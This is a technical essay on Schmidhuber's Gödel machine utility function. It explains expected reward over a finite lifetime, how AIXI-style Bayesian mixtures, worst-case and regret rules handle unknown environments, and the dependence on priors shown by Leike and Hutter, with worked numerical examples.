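# Formal utility functions for reinforcement-learning agents with uncertain environment models and finite lifetimes

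## What does the utility formula say?

Reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn to act well from numerical rewards. A utility function assigns a number to each situation the program may face, with higher numbers for better prospects. From 2003 onwards, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a utility function for a machine with a single, finite lifetime in an environment whose workings it may not know. The formula fits on one line but is harder to interpret, because it averages over probabilities that the machine may be unable to state, because it includes a lifetime that the machine's own actions can lengthen, and because Schmidhuber meant the machine to apply the formula to its own program.

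### Agents, environments and expected reward

An agent is a system that chooses actions. Its environment is whatever those actions affect and whatever sends the agent its inputs. At each discrete time step, the agent outputs an action, such as a control signal to a robot's motors, and the environment sends back an input. Part of that input is the reward, a real number that may be negative (a robot that bumps into an obstacle might get −1). The history is the sequence of actions and inputs so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action.

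The same action can lead to different inputs at different times, so we describe the environment with a probability distribution. A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. For an environment, it gives the probability of each next input after any history and any action. The letter μ (mu) stands for the environment's true distribution, whether or not the agent knows it.

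The expectation of an uncertain quantity is its average, with each possible value weighted by its probability. If a reward is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, even though no single step gives a reward of 0.8. A conditional expectation is the average given certain facts, written with a vertical bar between the uncertain quantity and those facts. The expected total of several rewards equals the sum of their expectations, even when one reward depends on another.

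### Equation (1) and its symbols

Schmidhuber (2003) introduced the formula in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report he revised several times, as the typical goal of a Gödel machine. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that acts in its environment by some ordinary initial method while searching for a proof that a particular rewrite of its own code would have higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

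The formula has two printed forms. The simpler one is in Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a conference chapter of 2005:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\,\right] \qquad (1)$$

In the formula, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$ (tau), a running index. The sign Σ adds up these rewards from the present step, $time$, to $T$, the last step of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ takes the expectation of that sum under the distribution μ, and the bar means that $s$ and $Env$ are taken as given. Utility is therefore the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, given its own present state, $s$, and that of its environment, $Env$. Schmidhuber calls this a "value to go" function.

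The symbol $s$ covers more than one might guess. It is the complete state of the machine, written as a string of bits: its memory, a clock that holds the current step number (which is why $time$ counts as a function of $s$), the latest input $x$, the latest output $y$, and the program $p$ that the machine is running. The reward for the current step also sits inside $s$. $Env$ is the state of the environment at the same moment. Schmidhuber leaves the set of possible environmental states open, to be filled in for each problem. A fixed function $F$ describes the hardware, and it computes the machine's next state from the present pair:

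$$s(t) = F(s(t-1),\, Env(t-1)).$$

The environment changes at the same time, possibly at random, and its changes may depend on what the machine has put out earlier.

The 2005 chapter describes the remaining symbol, μ, as a possibly unknown distribution from a set $M$ of possible distributions, where $M$ reflects whatever is known about the environment's reactions. The size of $M$ determines how much this assumes about the environment, and Schmidhuber considers a range of cases in the technical report. In the broadest, $M$ may contain every distribution that a computer could calculate from the history, or even some that a computer could only approximate in the limit. A narrower assumption is that the current input always identifies the state of the environment, as in most earlier work on reinforcement learning. In the narrowest case, the environment is fully predictable, so $M$ has a single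 member and there is no uncertainty to average over.

For example, suppose that the machine's life lasts exactly three steps, so $T = 3$, and that a reward of 1 arrives at each step with probability 0.8 whatever the machine does. At step 1 the sum has three terms, each with expectation 0.8, so utility is 2.4. At step 2 two terms remain and utility is 1.6. At step 3 one term remains and utility is 0.8. Utility falls only because fewer steps remain, and the reward from each past step drops out of the sum whether it arrived or not.

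These figures are utilities before the current reward is known. Schmidhuber includes $r(t)$ in $s(t)$, so under a strict reading of (1) the first term would already be known, and utility at step 1 would be 2.6 if the reward had come and 1.6 if it had not. The average of those two numbers, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, is again 2.4, so the choice of reading makes no substantive difference here.

### One life, and only what remains of it

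Schmidhuber gives the hardware "a single life", which runs from step 1 to step $T$. The machine cannot reset and start again with what it has learned, and it has no separate training period in which failures don't count. Every experiment uses up steps in which the machine could have been collecting reward.

An example in *The New AI*, Schmidhuber's (2003) survey of his group's work, shows why this matters. An agent faces two boxes and may open one of them in each trial. In trial $n$ the left box holds $100n$ Swiss francs and the right box holds $2^n$, but the agent does not know this in advance. In trial 9 the left box still holds more, 900 francs against 512. In trial 10 the right box holds more, 1,024 francs against 1,000, and the gap then grows very fast. A method that picks whichever policy did best over the first nine trials will keep opening the left box. Schmidhuber uses the example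 to distinguish mere search from reinforcement learning, in which a good learner should work out the rule behind the payments and switch to the right box in trial 10 without having seen its contents. For a machine with a single life, the whole sequence is one stream of reward, and equation (1) at trial 10 covers only the rewards from that trial onward.

By then an agent that always chose the left box has 4,500 francs. That sum does not appear in its utility. Leaving it out is harmless so long as the aim is a plain total, because the past adds the same amount to every option and cannot change their order. One version of the technical report has an axiom that makes the bookkeeping explicit. It writes $R(t_1, t_2)$ for the reward collected between two times and sets

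$$R(t_1, t_2) = r(t_1) + R(t_1 + 1, t_2),$$

so that the total from any step onwards is that step's reward plus the total from the next step. The report also allows the value of a whole life to be some other function of all its rewards and costs, and then the past might well matter. If the value of a life were its single worst reward, for example, a machine that had already suffered a very bad step would have nothing left to protect.

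Equation (1) also has no discount factor, which most traditional work in reinforcement learning uses to make later rewards count for less. A reward at step $T$ counts as much as one now. Because the agent's life is finite, the sum stays finite without discounting, provided that the individual rewards are bounded.

Schmidhuber writes that the machine's lifetime $T$ "may or may not be known in advance", and that the formula takes into account the possibility of extending the expected lifespan through appropriate actions. $T$ is then an uncertain quantity under the expectation, and the machine's actions can change it. For example, a robot that recharges its battery in time extends its lifetime, which adds terms to the sum.

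### Where the policy went

Textbook notation looks different. Sequential decision theory, as Schmidhuber summarises it in the survey, shows how to maximize total expected reward, or value, when μ is known. In the usual symbols the value of a policy π (pi) in an environment μ, after a history $h$ that has reached step $t$, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = E^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\,\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; h\,\right].$$

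The superscript π means that the agent acts according to policy π. Somebody outside the agent could find the best policy on paper by holding μ fixed, trying different policies in the formula, and keeping the one with the highest value.

Equation (1) does not need π because $s$ includes the program that will choose the machine's actions. Together with the hardware function $F$, that program determines how the machine will respond to anything the environment does. Comparing two ways of behaving therefore means comparing two states of the machine with different programs. The 2005 chapter compares two states that differ in only one bit, which determines whether a proposed rewrite goes ahead.

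This changes more than the notation, because a program has to compute its action, whereas a textbook policy is a mathematical rule that yields its action at once. In Schmidhuber's set-up, one time step is one elementary operation of the hardware, not one exchange of action and input, and a new input arrives only after the program has executed an instruction that requests it. Computation therefore uses up part of the machine's lifetime. The axioms that define reward can also penalize each hardware instruction directly.

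To extend the earlier example, suppose that the present program earns 0.8 per step on average, and that a better one would earn 0.9 but takes one step without reward to install. With $n$ steps of life left, staying put has utility $0.8n$ and switching has utility $0.9(n-1)$. For $n = 3$ these are 2.4 and 1.8, so the machine should leave its program alone. At $n = 9$ both are 7.2. From $n = 10$ onwards switching has the higher utility, though at $n = 10$ the difference is only 8.1 to 8.0. The same improvement is therefore worth making early in life but not near the end. Schmidhuber makes the general point in the technical report that the expected utility of a self-change may vary as the machine consumes its lifetime.

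Another difference is that $V$ is conditioned on the whole history, while $u$ is conditioned on $Env$ and $s$, which contains only the history the machine has stored. If $Env$ fully describes the surroundings and μ is known, no relevant information is lost, because the current states of the machine and its surroundings contain everything that affects the future. If μ is unknown, the history the machine has forgotten might have contained evidence about it.

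### Conditioning on a state that the machine cannot see

$Env$ is the odder of the two facts after the conditioning bar. Schmidhuber allows environments that the machine can observe only in part, so the machine generally does not know the value of $Env$, even though its utility is a function of $Env$.

We can read $u$ as a quantity that exists whether or not anyone can calculate it. Suppose the environment is in one of two hidden conditions, which lasts for the machine's whole life. Reward arrives with probability 0.9 per step in the first condition and 0.7 in the second. With three steps left, $u(s, Env)$ is 2.7 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. One of these numbers is the machine's utility, but the machine cannot determine which.

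The machine may not have to compute the two expected utilities, because, as Schmidhuber remarks, a proof in favour of a rewrite need only show which is higher. His example is a change that doubles the speed of some subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to carry out, which is worth making whatever the exact utilities are. Likewise, if a rewrite raises the chance of reward by 0.05 in both hidden conditions, the machine can show that the rewrite is an improvement without knowing $Env$.

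A problem arises when a rewrite helps in one condition and hurts in the other. Suppose it raises 0.9 to 0.95 but lowers 0.7 to 0.5. No single argument covering both conditions can then decide whether to accept the rewrite, so the machine must estimate how probable each condition is given what it has observed. If the two are equally probable, the old program has an average utility of 2.4 and the new one 2.175, so the machine should reject the rewrite. But these averages are conditional on $s$ alone, so they are not the function $u(s, Env)$ of equation (1), and computing them requires probabilities for the hidden condition that the formula does not show.

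Schmidhuber's examples suggest that he allowed both readings. The theorem that the machine must prove compares utilities for the actual $Env$ at a given time. In one version of the technical report, a sample theorem about future inputs conditions only on the machine's state: given $s$, there is a step within the next 15,597 at which a certain pattern of input bits has a probability above 0.998. Presumably a machine would use theorems of the second kind to prove the first, though the definition of $u$ does not specify how to eliminate the unseen part of the environment.

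### Other utilities, and changes in the wording

Schmidhuber presents equation (1) as a "typical" utility function, not a required one. The technical report and the journal article *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) both name two alternatives directly after it: favouring improvements in worst-case rather than expected performance, and favouring a higher reward per time interval. The second alternative can change which action an agent chooses. Given a choice between a total reward of 2 over two remaining steps and 3 over four, an agent maximizing equation (1) would choose the latter, while one maximizing reward per step would choose the former, which yields 1 per step against 0.75. An agent that maximizes reward per step therefore has less reason to value a long life for its own sake. The 2005 chapter has no such passage after the formula, but it makes the same point when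 comparing the Gödel machine with AIXI(t,l), a computable relative of Marcus Hutter's idealized reward-maximizing agent AIXI. Schmidhuber counts it as an advantage of the Gödel machine that it can use any formalizable utility function, including worst-case reward.

The explanation of the symbols barely changes across these publications. The 2009 article makes two additions that leave the formula unchanged. It notes that the hardware could be a recurrent neural network, a network whose activity feeds back into itself, in which case the program $p$ may correspond to an initial pattern of activation. It also refers to the reward of an "embedded agent".

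The upper limit of the sum changed in the later papers. In the version of the technical report dated 27 December 2004, it is the expected lifetime, $E_\mu(T \mid s, Env)$. Schmidhuber's survey of November 2003 had similarly described the goal as the expected future reward in the expected remaining lifetime. The 2005 chapter and the 2009 article both use $T$ instead. The two forms agree when the lifetime is certain, but can otherwise give very different values. Suppose a machine at step 1 is equally likely to live for one step or three, and the only reward is 9 at step 3. The expected lifetime is two steps, so the older sum stops before the reward and gives 0. The newer sum gives half of 9, or 4.5, which is the machine's actual expected reward. If the expected lifetime were 2.4 steps, the older sum would also have no definite last term without a rounding rule. The later form looks like a correction,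 although neither of the later papers comments on the change.

The description of μ also varies, and the later wording is harder to work with. In one version of the technical report, μ is "some axiomatized prior distribution", encoded in the machine's axioms about the environment. A prior is a stated assignment of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, so the expectation in (1) has a definite value for each pair of states. In the December 2004 version, the chapter and the 2009 article, μ is instead a possibly unknown distribution from the set $M$. If $M$ has many members, equation (1) gives a separate utility for each, and the definition includes no rule for combining these utilities into one number or choosing among them.

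## How is expected reward defined when the environment is unknown?

The expectation in equation (1) is defined only for a specific μ, but the agent may know only that μ is in $M$. Changing the program may then raise utility under one member of $M$ and lower it under another.

### What the axioms say about μ

A Gödel machine's knowledge of its surroundings is encoded in environment axioms, which state how its inputs depend on its outputs. The machine may use these axioms in proofs without proving them. In the 2006 version of the technical report, Schmidhuber gives the example of knowing that μ lies in a given set $M$. He mentions an unknown but deterministic computer program drawn from the Speed Prior, in addition to the candidates discussed above, which range from all computable distributions to a single predictable environment. The Speed Prior, which he had proposed earlier, gives low probability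 to environments that are hard to compute.

Unlike the other candidates, the Speed Prior assigns probabilities to the possible programs, so we can average over them to get a single expected reward. The set of all computable distributions, for example, doesn't specify how much weight each member should get. Schmidhuber assumes the Speed Prior in his example of a robot searching an unfamiliar environment for gasoline, so the expectation there is well defined.

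His sample theorem about future inputs points a different way. In the 2006 version it begins with "for all μ in $M$", and in simplified form it reads

$$\forall \mu \in M\ \ \exists t < t_1 + 15597:\quad P_\mu(\text{pattern at step } t \mid s(t_1)) > 0.998,$$

where $t_1$ is the present step and $t$ a later one. The order of the two quantifiers matters, because the step $t$ may differ from one distribution to the next. Suppose the pattern is almost certain at step 100 under one distribution and at step 200 under another. The theorem then holds, but an agent that considers the two equally likely may give the pattern only about an even chance at either step.

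The target theorem, which the machine must prove before a rewrite, has no such quantifier. It compares two values of $u$, and μ appears inside $u$ as a free variable. Logicians conventionally read a theorem with a free variable as true for every value of that variable, so a rewrite would have to be better under every member of $M$. But in the same passage Schmidhuber calls μ an "axiomatized prior distribution", which sounds like one distribution that the machine already has. I doubt that the text can settle the matter, so I will set out what each reading would require of the machine.

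### Four rules and one example

Let $u_\mu(a)$ be the expected reward from now on if the agent takes option $a$ and μ is the true distribution. An option can be an action, a policy or a rewrite. The most cautious rule prefers $a$ to $b$ only if

$$u_\mu(a) > u_\mu(b) \quad \text{for every } \mu \in M.$$

A Bayesian agent instead gives each distribution ν (nu) in $M$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the option that maximizes the weighted average:

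$$\max_a \sum_{\nu \in M} w_\nu\, u_\nu(a).$$

The worst-case rule needs no weights. It judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst:

$$\max_a\, \min_{\mu \in M} u_\mu(a).$$

The minimax regret rule also does without weights. The regret of an option under μ is the amount by which it falls short of the best option for that μ, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

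$$\min_a\, \max_{\mu \in M} \big[\max_b u_\mu(b) - u_\mu(a)\big].$$

Suppose $M$ contains only μ₁ and μ₂, and the agent must choose between options A and B. In the table, $w$ is the weight of μ₁.

| Option | Under μ₁ | Under μ₂ | Weighted average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 + 7w | 3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 + 2w | 4 | 4 |

Neither option is better under both distributions, so the cautious rule doesn't rank them. A machine that needs a proof before it changes anything would therefore keep whichever of A or B it already has. The weighted average favours A when $w$ is above 1/5. The worst-case rule picks B, because 4 is more than 3. Minimax regret picks A, because A earns only 1 less than B under μ₂, while B earns 4 less than A under μ₁.

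If $M$ is finite and one option is better under every μ, all four rules agree. Schmidhuber's example of a change that takes few resources and doubles the speed of a subroutine is presumably meant as such a case. He also lists "worst case" performance as an alternative to equation (1), which suggests that he did not intend (1) as a worst-case rule. But by "worst case" he may have meant the worst outcome rather than the worst distribution. The worst-case rule above uses the worst distribution, so it would count A's 10 under μ₁ as 10 even if it were the average of 20 and 0.

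The size of $M$ matters as much as the rule. The broadest candidate for $M$ is the set of all computable distributions, with rewards between 0 and 1. It includes an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. For any next action, it also includes an environment that gives 1 forever after that action and 0 forever after any other, and another with these rewards reversed. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) builds several proofs from environments of this sort. With these environments in $M$, the three unweighted rules cannot rank two options that begin with different actions, because neither option is better in every environment, both have a lowest value of 0, and both have the largest possible regret. Only an agent that assigns weights to the environments can still distinguish between the options.

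### The mixture and AIXI

The weighted average has another description. We can combine the members of $M$ into one distribution, the mixture

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu \in M} w_\nu\, \nu,$$

and take the expectation in (1) under ξ (xi) instead of μ. The two calculations agree because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the distribution:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu \in M} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* developed the theory of agents that maximize this value for a general set $M$. He assumes that $M$ contains the true distribution and that the agent's weights express its degrees of belief before it has seen anything.

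As inputs arrive, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of the inputs so far under ν and divides by their probability under ξ. Suppose μ₁ in the example starts with a weight of 0.1, so B has a higher expected reward than A, 4.2 compared with 3.7. An input then arrives with probability 0.9 under μ₁ and 0.3 under μ₂. The new weight of μ₁ is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. If both options are still available with the same rewards, A now has the higher expected reward, 4.75 compared with 4.5 for B.

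The same calculation also gives the value of information. With equal weights, the best option is A, with an expected reward of 6.5. An agent that first learned which distribution is true would choose A under μ₁ and B under μ₂, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.5 of reward for an experiment that identifies the true distribution. Schmidhuber makes this point about the Gödel machine, which might rewrite itself to run experiments because their expected utility is higher, even if the results later favour its old behaviour.

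AIXI is the agent we get by taking this reading of the expectation with the broadest practical $M$. It includes every environment that a computer can approximate from below, in a sense that also admits environments that may stop producing inputs. The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief:

$$w_\nu \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a chosen universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. An environment with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. At step $t$, after history $h$, AIXI takes the action that maximizes

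$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{x_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_T}\sum_{x_T}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_T)\;\xi(x_t \ldots x_T \mid h, a_t \ldots a_T),$$

where $a$ stands for actions, $x$ for inputs and $r$ for the rewards they contain. We can work through it from the right. For each possible history up to the last step, we find the best last action, then the best action before it given that the last will be the best one, and so on back to the present. Later actions depend on inputs that the agent hasn't yet seen, so the plan already allows for what it will learn.

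Hutter proved two things about such agents. The first is that they are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in $M$ and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, because all the weights are positive, but this is impossible because the agent already maximizes that average.

His other result concerns long lives. A policy is self-optimizing if, as the lifetime $T$ grows, its average reward per step approaches the best average that an agent could reach by knowing μ from the start. Some sets $M$ allow no such policy. Hutter showed that whenever $M$ allows one, the policy that maximizes reward under ξ is self-optimizing as well. The argument rests on the inequality

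$$V^*_\mu - V^{\xi}_\mu \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_{\nu \in M} w_\nu \Delta_\nu,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the best possible value in the true environment, $V^{\xi}_\mu$ is what the mixture agent gets there, and $\Delta_\nu$ is the shortfall of some comparison policy in environment ν. If the comparison policy's average shortfall per step goes to zero everywhere, so does the mixture agent's. The factor $1/w_\mu$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, so it disappears in the limit. In a life of fixed length it may be very large. For an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$ it is about a million.

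Hutter considers, for example, Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. He calls them ergodic if some policy keeps returning to every state. In an ergodic process, an agent can act at random for about $T^{2/3}$ steps, estimate how the environment works, and then exploit what it has learned. This works because every state remains reachable after an early mistake. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that lives for a million steps needs about 10,000 steps of exploration, and its average loss per step is on the order of 0.01.

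### How much depends on the weights?

The self-optimizing theorem does not apply to AIXI's own $M$. This class contains environments in which the first action leads either to reward forever or to none, and others in which the same actions have the opposite effects, so no policy can do well in both. Leike and Hutter add that Pareto optimality does not help either, because the same environments make every policy Pareto-optimal. For any policy that might seem to beat a given one, there is an environment that punishes it at the first point where the two differ.

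AIXI maximizes the weighted average, and the weights depend on the universal Turing machine. A different machine is in effect a different programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. In the A/B example, suppose μ₁ and μ₂ have equally short programs in one language, so each has weight ½ and the agent chooses A. In a second language, the program for μ₁ is three bits longer, so its weight falls to 1/9. This is below the 1/5 threshold, so the agent chooses B.

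Dependence on the choice of machine does limited harm in prediction. When an agent only predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine alters the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant, and the agent sees the right answer after each guess. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter use two constructions to show how much harm the choice of machine can do in that case.

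Their indifference prior applies to agents with a known finite lifetime. With a life of one step and two possible actions, the altered machine reads one extra bit at the start of every program, and if that bit is 1, it swaps the agent's two actions before running the rest. Every program that rewards the first action now has a counterpart of equal length that gives the same reward for the second, so the two actions have equal value. With one extra bit for each step of life, all policies have equal value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

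A dogmatic prior keeps the agent following a chosen computable policy π by giving high weight to an environment that punishes any departure from π. This environment behaves as the original mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter combine it with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, for some small ε. If rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, that is just under 0.01, so the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns that departing would not really be punished, because both parts of the mixture make identical predictions about everything it sees while it follows π. For example, if π predicts one bit in three correctly, the agent will keep following it, although random guessing would get half of them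 right.

The result is even stronger when the agent's lifetime is finite. For any policy, there is a universal mixture under which that policy is the only optimal one throughout the agent's life. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXI(t,l), AIXI's computable relative, from acting at all. So if we read equation (1) as an average under ξ, we can infer very little from it about how the agent should act until we choose the weights.

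### Replies to the objection

Restricting the choice to natural machines may not avoid both problems. Leike and Hutter call these two machines unnatural and consider a test for naturalness, which is that two machines should each be able to imitate the other with a short program. Their figures suggest that the test would rule out only the indifference machine. Imitating the original machine on the indifference machine takes one extra bit for each step of life, which is a lot for a long life. On the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01, it takes only seven extra bits, and imitation in the other direction also takes only a short program if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. The test also needs a reference machine to start from, so it does not settle which machine to choose.

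*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a later paper, defends the preference for simple environments as "not an arbitrary choice" but one with a basis in algorithmic information theory. It describes AIXI as optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This is correct, but an agent with a dogmatic prior is optimal under its own prior in the same sense. The defence supports favouring short programs in general, but it does not supply the few bits that separate A from B, or a sensible agent from a dogmatic one.

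Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by simply maximizing expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally and describes Thompson sampling as one way to alleviate this. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred would come from the original mixture, so the agent would probably depart from π eventually and find out whether the threat was real.

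If the threat is real, the agent loses everything from then on. Leike and Hutter raise this difficulty about BayesExp, an exploring agent that approaches optimal behaviour in the long run whatever the machine, but only by taking actions it knows are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. They also note that an agent can meet this long-run standard by falling into a trap, since behaving optimally inside a trap is easy. I think exploring is therefore a weaker reply than it looks for an agent with one finite life.

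We can also shrink $M$ to ergodic Markov decision processes. Leike and Hutter confirm that the mixture agent then ends up acting optimally for any positive weights, provided it looks further and further ahead as it ages. The dependence on weights is serious only when environments in $M$ allow mistakes that the agent can't undo or, as with the indifference prior, when the agent's lifetime is too short for the evidence to correct the weights.

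### Planning for the worst distribution

The worst-case rule uses no weights. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) provides its standard justification, showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. The most distinctive axiom is a preference for hedging. Suppose one bet pays 10 under μ₁ and nothing under μ₂, and another pays the reverse. Half of each pays 5 in both cases, so the worst-case rule values the combination at 5 but each bet alone at 0. A Bayesian with equal weights values all three at 5.

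Their set represents a person's beliefs, and it need not contain everything the person cannot rule out. This matters for equation (1), where $M$ stands for whatever is known about the environment. We have seen that the rule gives no guidance if $M$ includes an environment that never gives any reward, so somebody has to decide which possibilities are worth guarding against. That decision is less exact than a set of weights, but the formula still leaves it open.

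A more technical problem arises when the agent chooses more than once. Suppose it will receive the input "left" or "right", each with probability ½ under both μ₁ and μ₂, so it learns nothing from the input about which is true. After "left", it must choose between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble worth 6 under μ₁ and 0 under μ₂. After "right", it has no choice and gets 0 under μ₁ or 10 under μ₂.

Before the input arrives, a plan to take the gamble is worth 3 under μ₁ and 5 under μ₂, and a plan to take the sure reward is worth 1 under μ₁ and 6 under μ₂. The worst cases are 3 and 1, so the agent plans to gamble. If "left" then arrives, the gamble's worst case falls to 0 and the sure reward's is 2, so the agent switches to the sure reward. The possible reward of 10 after "right" had raised the gamble's value under μ₂, but "left" rules it out. A Bayesian agent would take the gamble whenever μ₁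 had a weight above 1/3, and would make the same choice before and after the input.

Robust Markov decision processes avoid the conflict by changing what the worst case means. Each pair of a state and an action has its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions for the next state, and an imagined opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst one afresh at every step. With $r$ for the immediate reward and $s'$ for the next state, the agent can then work backwards from the end of its life:

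$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} E_P\big[r + V(s')\big].$$

In the example, the environment could now behave as μ₂ after "left" and as μ₁ after "right". The plan to gamble is then worth 0 in the worst case and the plan to take the sure reward is worth 1, so the agent plans to take the sure reward and later does. This makes the agent consistent, but it has to guard against a combination of μ₁ and μ₂ that it had originally ruled out.

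### Regret, and learning under the worst case

A problem with minimax regret is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose the example also has an option C that yields 0 under μ₁ and 9 under μ₂. The best result under μ₂ is now 9, so the largest regret rises from 1 to 6 for A and from 4 to 5 for B, while C's is 10. The rule now picks B, although the rewards of A and B have not changed. This would be awkward for a Gödel machine, whose proof searcher keeps producing new candidate programs. Randomizing also changes the answer. With only A and B available, an agent that takes A with probability 4/5 and B otherwise has an expected regret of 0.8 under either distribution, compared with a largest regret of 1 for A alone.

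Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, combine regret with the worst-case rule. They argue that an agent cannot realistically assume that one of its hypotheses describes the physical world exactly, because the world is far more complex than the agent and also contains it. Each of their hypotheses is therefore a partial description, which assigns to every action a convex set of distributions over outcomes (one that contains all mixtures of its members). One of their examples is a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move but can only narrow down how people will behave. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply a related idea to AIXI. They treat probability missing from its hypotheses as ignorance and compute expected utility with the Choquet integral.

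For a given hypothesis, Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is the reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis was true. Regret is the total shortfall from this benchmark over all rounds, where nature can choose any distribution the hypothesis permits and respond to the agent's earlier actions. They do not compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, because regret measured that way grows exponentially with the number of steps in some robust decision processes.

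Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague description and a precise one may both fit the same environment. Suppose the vague one guarantees a reward of 0.4 per round and the precise one 0.6. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis will earn about 0.6 or more per round on average in the long run. Its reward is therefore not limited to what the most pessimistic member of its original set would give, which partly answers the usual complaint about worst-case reasoning.

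The guarantee needs many rounds. For a robust decision process that the agent repeats in $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows no faster than

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A N},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, whereas the best earlier bound they cite shrinks only as $1/\sqrt[3]{N}$. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the bound assumes that the agent can start again after each episode. A machine whose whole life is one episode has $N = 1$. If no step pays more than 1, it can't lose more than $H$ in total, and the bound is never lower than that.

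## What if the length of life is unknown or unlimited?

Even an agent that knows μ exactly needs to know where the sum in equation (1) stops. If $T$ is a known number, the agent can calculate its best policy by a standard method. If $T$ is uncertain, each future reward is weighted by the agent's chance of being alive to receive it. If $T$ has no upper limit, the expected total may be infinite, or there may be no best policy.

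### A known last step

The standard method is backward induction, the same working back from the last step that solves AIXI's formula. Let $V_t(h)$ be the highest reward the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards after history $h$. Nothing remains to be earned after the last step, so $V_{T+1} = 0$. For earlier steps,

$$V_t(h) = \max_a E_\mu\big[\,r(t) + V_{t+1}(h') \;\big|\; h, a\,\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history once the agent has taken action $a$ and received the next input.

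Suppose an agent lives for three steps and may accept one offer in its life. Each step brings an offer of 0, 6 or 9 with equal probability, and the agent can't return to an offer it has refused. At step 3 it should accept any offer, so arriving there without having accepted anything is worth 5 on average. At step 2 it should therefore refuse 0 but accept 6 or 9, which makes arriving at step 2 worth (5 + 6 + 9)/3, or about 6.67. At step 1 an offer of 6 is less than that, so the agent should accept only 9. The policy it calculated at the start includes both refusing 6 at step 1 and accepting 6 at step 2, so the agent doesn't change its plan between the two steps.

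In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter agrees that counting rewards up to a known lifetime is correct, but points out that the lifetime is usually unknown. How long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how good its outputs are.

### Survival as a weight on reward

To handle an uncertain $T$, let $\mathbb{1}[T \ge \tau]$ be 1 if the agent is still alive at step $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. We can then extend the sum beyond the end of life, because every extra term is zero:

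$$\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) = \sum_{\tau = t}^{\infty} \mathbb{1}[T \ge \tau]\, r(\tau).$$

Now we take the expectation of each term separately. This is legitimate if rewards are never negative, or if the expected sum of their absolute values is finite. A term contributes nothing when the agent is dead, so its expectation is the probability of being alive times the average reward in the cases where the agent is alive:

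$$E\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\right] = \sum_{\tau = t}^{\infty} P(T \ge \tau)\; E\big[r(\tau) \mid T \ge \tau\big].$$

Everything here is conditional on what the agent knows at step $t$, including the fact that it is alive.

The condition $T \ge \tau$ in the second factor matters when reward and lifespan are correlated. Suppose an agent is equally likely to live one step and earn 10, or to live nine steps and earn 1 per step. Its expected total is (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5. Multiplying the average lifetime, 5, by the average reward rate, 5.5, incorrectly gives 27.5. The identity gives 9.5 because it counts an average reward of 5.5 at step 1 and a reward of 1 with probability ½ at each of the next eight steps.

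In the simplest case, the agent survives from each step to the next with probability 0.99, whatever it does. Its chance of being alive $n$ steps from now is $0.99^n$, so the expected total is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 0.99^{\,n}\; E\big[r(t+n) \mid T \ge t+n\big].$$
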